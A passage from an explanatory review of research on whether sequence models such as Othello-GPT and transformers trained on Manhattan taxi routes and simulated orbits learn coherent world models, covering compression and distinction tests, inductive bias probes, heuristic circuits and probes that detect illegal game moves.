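The routes E and EE end at corners 1 and 2, so the network should tell them apart, a requirement called *distinction*. The next move can't reveal the difference, because E and W are legal at both corners. But WW is legal from corner 2 and not from corner 1. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other, though that continuation may be long. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, players drop discs into seven columns of 1,000 rows until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move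 in over 99% of states.

A network "allows" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 0.01. The distinction test uses a list of continuations that are legal from one state but become illegal from the other only at the last move. For corners 2 and 1, the continuations of up to four moves on this list are WW, EWWW and WEWW. Recall is the share of the list that the network allows after EE but not after E, so a network that gets two of the three right scores 2/3. Precision is the share of the continuations the network allows after EE but not after E that really are legal from one state and not the other. The compression test compares two routes to the same state, and the network fails if it allows any continuation after one route but not the other.

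### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues converted taxi rides into sequences that list an origin, a destination and the compass direction of each turn. They trained transformers on three kinds of route through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location decoded by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
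| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

All three networks track the car almost perfectly by the usual measures, but none passes the compression test for more than half of the states.

The scores for shortest paths are low partly because the test counts every legal turn as correct. Most legal turns lead away from the destination, so a network trained on shortest paths should give them almost no probability, which lowers its recall. Random walks include every legal turn, so the 50% in the last row is stronger evidence of failure.

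Even that figure should be read with care, because the test is very strict. The team sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and checked every direction in them after the other route. If each continuation has 50 directions, that makes 1,500 checks, and independent errors in about one check in 2,000 would be enough to make half of the states fail. The same network scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn.

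The researchers drew a map from 6,400 of the network's routes to test whether the network had a good map and made occasional slips. Their procedure added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map contained streets that had impossible orientations and passed over other streets. As a control, they drew a second map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes don't look like random slips.

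The consequences appear when routes include detours. The network trained on shortest paths completed 99% of its routes legally, but only 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal turns, and 8% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% when they replaced half of its turns, so its compression errors evidently did little harm on this task.

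### Random and championship Othello

The same tests distinguish between the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues trained. The last column gives the share of games that stayed legal when random legal moves replaced 10% of the network's own.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
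| Championship | 0 | 65 | 27 | 5 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks trained on random data recover more structure than those trained on real games. The amount of data is an obvious alternative explanation, since the championship network was trained on less than a hundredth as many games. Good players also avoid most legal moves, which lowers recall for the same reason as in the taxi data.

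They add that the two networks perform similarly on earlier measures, but in Li and colleagues' figures, the championship network did clearly worse on both legal moves and probe accuracy.

The 98% result is good evidence that Othello-GPT is consistent, but mainly in openings. The test boards had to occur in at least two of 1,000 random games, and random games rarely share a board after the first several moves. Balogh and Jelasity also compare outputs with the true rules, and their adversarial chess games show how much an average over ordinary positions can miss.

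Language models had similar trouble with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues for both sets only 21% of the time.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ask what a network does with its state when it has to learn something new. They call their method an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others when the data allow several. For Othello, the procedure is:

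1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, so that any two move sequences leading to the same board share a label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences. Repeat this with new labels until there are 100 copies.
3. Have every copy label the same held-out sequences.
4. Measure how often the copies agree on two sequences with the same board (respecting state) and how often they differ on two sequences with different boards (distinguishing state). Rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

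In the four-street town, a copy that has learned the label for E should give EEW the same label, even though EEW was not in its fine-tuning data.

The method avoids two weaknesses of activation probes. It depends only on whether two states are the same, so it gives the same result whether the state is described as "black or white" or "mine or yours". If several descriptions of the state are decodable, it can also indicate which of them guides new learning, whereas a probe would succeed on all of them.

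On Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.703 for respecting state and 0.624 for distinguishing it. The same architecture fine-tuned from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843, so pretraining improved neither measure. The pretrained transformer was worse at distinguishing different boards that allowed the same next moves (0.458) than other pairs of boards (0.625). Vafa and colleagues infer that networks trained to predict moves group boards by their legal moves instead of by their full state.

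Othello-GPT's board representation may still be useful for new tasks despite these results. A network that represents the board square by square gives similar activations to boards that differ by a disc or two, so it will tend to give them the same label. This lowers its score for distinguishing state, even though the similar activations reflect an accurate representation of the boards. The test also used only ten-move openings made from different orders of the same moves, and the scores depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 500 examples instead of 10, the transformer's score for respecting state fell from 0.862 to 0.578, while its score for distinguishing state rose from 0.363 to 0.853.

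The researchers also fine-tuned the networks to predict three ordinary facts about the board. Pretraining on move prediction raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on which colour has more discs, and from 85.5% to 96.5% on whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive-bias scores also did better on these tasks, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.97, but they give the correlations without signs. Their published scores yield correlations with accuracy of −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. Networks with higher scores did worse, mostly because an untrained recurrent network had by far the highest combined score and was among the least accurate on all three tasks. These results don't support the claim that the test predicts how well a network will transfer.

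*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) distinguishes using a world model from acquiring one, two abilities that this debate can confuse. It argues that the Othello edits support the view that the network uses its representation, but that a system can reason well with a model it has acquired and still lack a way to acquire another.

### Orbits without forces

The best-known result of the inductive bias probe concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law is

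F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems the search returned five different formulas, among them F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When a simple predictor received the true state instead, the same search found Newton's law every time.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, but the force is proportional to that mass, so the network may have been unable to infer the force from the orbit. The researchers allowed for this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which leaves distance as the only factor that changes. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Neither change led to Newton's law.

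*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training setup. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to show that neighbouring tokens stand for neighbouring places. A linear probe on the vectors for these tokens recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, which is a poor basis for computing distances.

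Researchers trained transformers to predict orbits from continuous coordinates, adding noise to the past positions during training so that small prediction errors would not build up. What the transformers learned depended on how far back their attention could reach. With a long history, the transformer fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did. When it could use only the most recent positions, it represented forces, as Newton did.

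This agrees with the finding that the original transformer lacked Newton's law, but it shows that transformers can learn force representations under other conditions. It also shows a limit of the test, because a network can correctly describe an orbit as an ellipse without using forces. The synthetic tasks were linear functions of masses, velocities and positions, so a network that represented the same orbit in another form could fail them. Choosing which state to test for is as much a problem here as it is with activation probes.

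### How Othello-GPT reaches its answers

Late in a game, Othello-GPT often finds the legal moves before it works out the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest this may be because it combines whether a square is empty with simpler clues, such as whether the square is on the border or surrounded by one player's discs. They couldn't tell whether the network stops working out the full board because the full board is no longer needed, or uses another method because the board has become too hard to compute.

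Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for the rules themselves. Under one rule in the first two layers, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 hold discs. The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct it. Across many positions, the decoded owner of a square changed back and forth from layer to layer, as expected if the network were adding up many fallible rules.

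They found similar specialization in the step from board to moves. Neurons (hidden units of the MLPs) in the fifth to seventh layers detected about three quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that make some move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99. This counts only neurons devoted to a single move. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps because corners are rarely playable early on. The researchers' best guess was that the network has only a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm.

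*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* uses small decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the true board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth layer, trees with at most four successive questions explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with the outputs of their trees left most legal-move predictions intact.

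The researchers then switched off the neurons tied to one pattern. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.8% of positions where a different pattern did. This roughly tenfold difference supports the trees' descriptions. However, in more than nine out of ten positions where the switched-off pattern made the move legal, the move kept at least 1% of its original probability, so the network must have other ways to predict it. The paper also mentions circuits, found by another researcher, that carry changes of ownership forward from move to move and don't work by such rules.

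### Do many local rules count against a world model?

Learning a separate rule for each square counts against a network having a world model, if a world model has to be compact and general. A person who understands Othello applies one rule about trapped discs everywhere on the board. A network that learns the rule separately for A4, B4 and C4 has missed what these cases have in common, and may fail on an arrangement that none of its rules covers. Lin and colleagues point out that even with millions of parameters, Othello-GPT makes errors that a simple program would not. Mitchell holds a similar view of world models, since she requires them to be abstract.

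Readers of the post answered that a correct algorithm would look much the same inside a transformer. Once compiled, an ordinary program for checking legal moves runs as a long series of local checks, and if they run in parallel, even their order disappears. A transformer also can't go through a game step by step as a person would. Which discs flip depends on who owns them, which depends on earlier flips, and a game has up to 60 moves while the network has eight layers. A layer can't use its own result for the board at move 20 to compute the board at move 21.

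One reader proposed that if a short description can generate all of the rules, the network has an algorithm that runs in parallel rather than a list of separate rules. Othello allows a direct test because rotating or reflecting the board turns each legal pattern into another. Researchers could check whether the rule for A4, B4 and C4 has counterparts of similar strength at all the corresponding positions. Many missing counterparts would favour the bag-of-heuristics explanation.

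The second answer is more convincing for the step from board to moves. A move is legal if at least one of a fixed set of patterns is present, so a neuron for each group of patterns is a reasonable way to apply the rule exactly. These neurons also implement rules about the board, so they need the board state to be available. The rule for A4, however, gives wrong intermediate answers, which is evidence against a clean procedure for updating the board, even if later layers correct nearly all of the errors. Neither finding affects the weaker claim that the network represents the current state.

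### One network, several sets of rules

Ordinary Othello can't show whether a network represents the board separately from the rules, because every game uses the same rules. To separate the two, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on equal mixtures of two games in *MetaOthello*. One variant of Othello flips only the two outermost trapped discs in a line. Another removes trapped discs from the board, starts from a different position and lets players move next to any disc of their own. A third keeps the normal rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

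Editing the board in one game with linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" trained on the other changed the predicted moves nearly as well as using the matching probes. This worked even for the variant that removes discs, which has a different condition for a legal move, so the same direction for "mine on C3" can evidently serve two sets of rules. The probe directions for the scrambled game were at first nearly orthogonal to those for normal Othello (a cosine similarity of 0.03), but a single rotation of the activation space at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98. Random directions aligned in the same way reached 0.68.

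The same moves can be legal in two games and still produce different boards, so the network also has to track which game is being played. For normal Othello and the variant with fewer flips, Chawla and colleagues traced this to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers. They steered the circuit in openings that fit both games and compared the probabilities of moves legal in only one of them. Normal Othello's share of that probability rose from 48% to 68% when they steered towards it and fell to 1% when they steered the other way. Steering another attention head in the fifth layer in the same way had no effect.

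The network behaved differently with the variant that removes discs. A sequence of more than about 12 moves that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from normal Othello, because the variant allows so many other continuations. On such sequences, probes decoded the normal board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with 67%. Steering the second layer towards the variant raised accuracy on the variant's board to 77%. Representing a board that hardly ever matters does little to improve prediction, so the low score is not evidence of a poor world model. A consistency test that required both boards would penalize the network for omitting a possibility that its training had made negligible.

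These experiments cover pairs of games in one small architecture, and the edits were applied at all eight layers at once. Within those limits, they are the clearest evidence so far that a transformer can use the same representation of the state for games with different rules.

### Decoding a broken rule

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) look for signs of the rules in Othello-GPT's activations. They divide illegal moves into three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping a disc, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. They generated 1,000 games by sampling from the network's predictions, and 885 contained no illegal move.

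They then took legal games and replaced one move in each with an illegal one. Linear probes trained on labelled examples separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe that also classified the kind of violation was correct 78% of the time.

Their other detector needs no labelled violations. It measures the distance between the activations for consecutive moves,

d(t) = ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖

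and compares it with the usual distance at that point in a game. The score is high when the steps become unusually short from move t onwards, judged over four moves on each side. This gave an AUROC of about 0.68 for illegal moves, with 0.76 for moves that trap nothing and 0.60 for moves on occupied squares. Measuring the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to about 0.75 for the best of eight designs. The scores for legal and illegal moves still overlap heavily, and at the threshold the researchers chose, 37% of legal moves in the comparison set off the detector too.

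The natural baseline is to flag moves that the network predicts with low probability. Othello-GPT gives illegal moves very little probability, so this baseline should score far above the step-length measure's 0.68. The step-length measure is more interesting as a sign that a violation disturbs how activations normally change during a game.

Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. They leave it to later work to test whether pushing the activations towards a particular violation makes the network commit it. Their probes read the activation at the illegal move, after the move has entered the input. By then the network is predicting the reply, so a trace of the violation in that activation can't have guided the choice of the illegal move.
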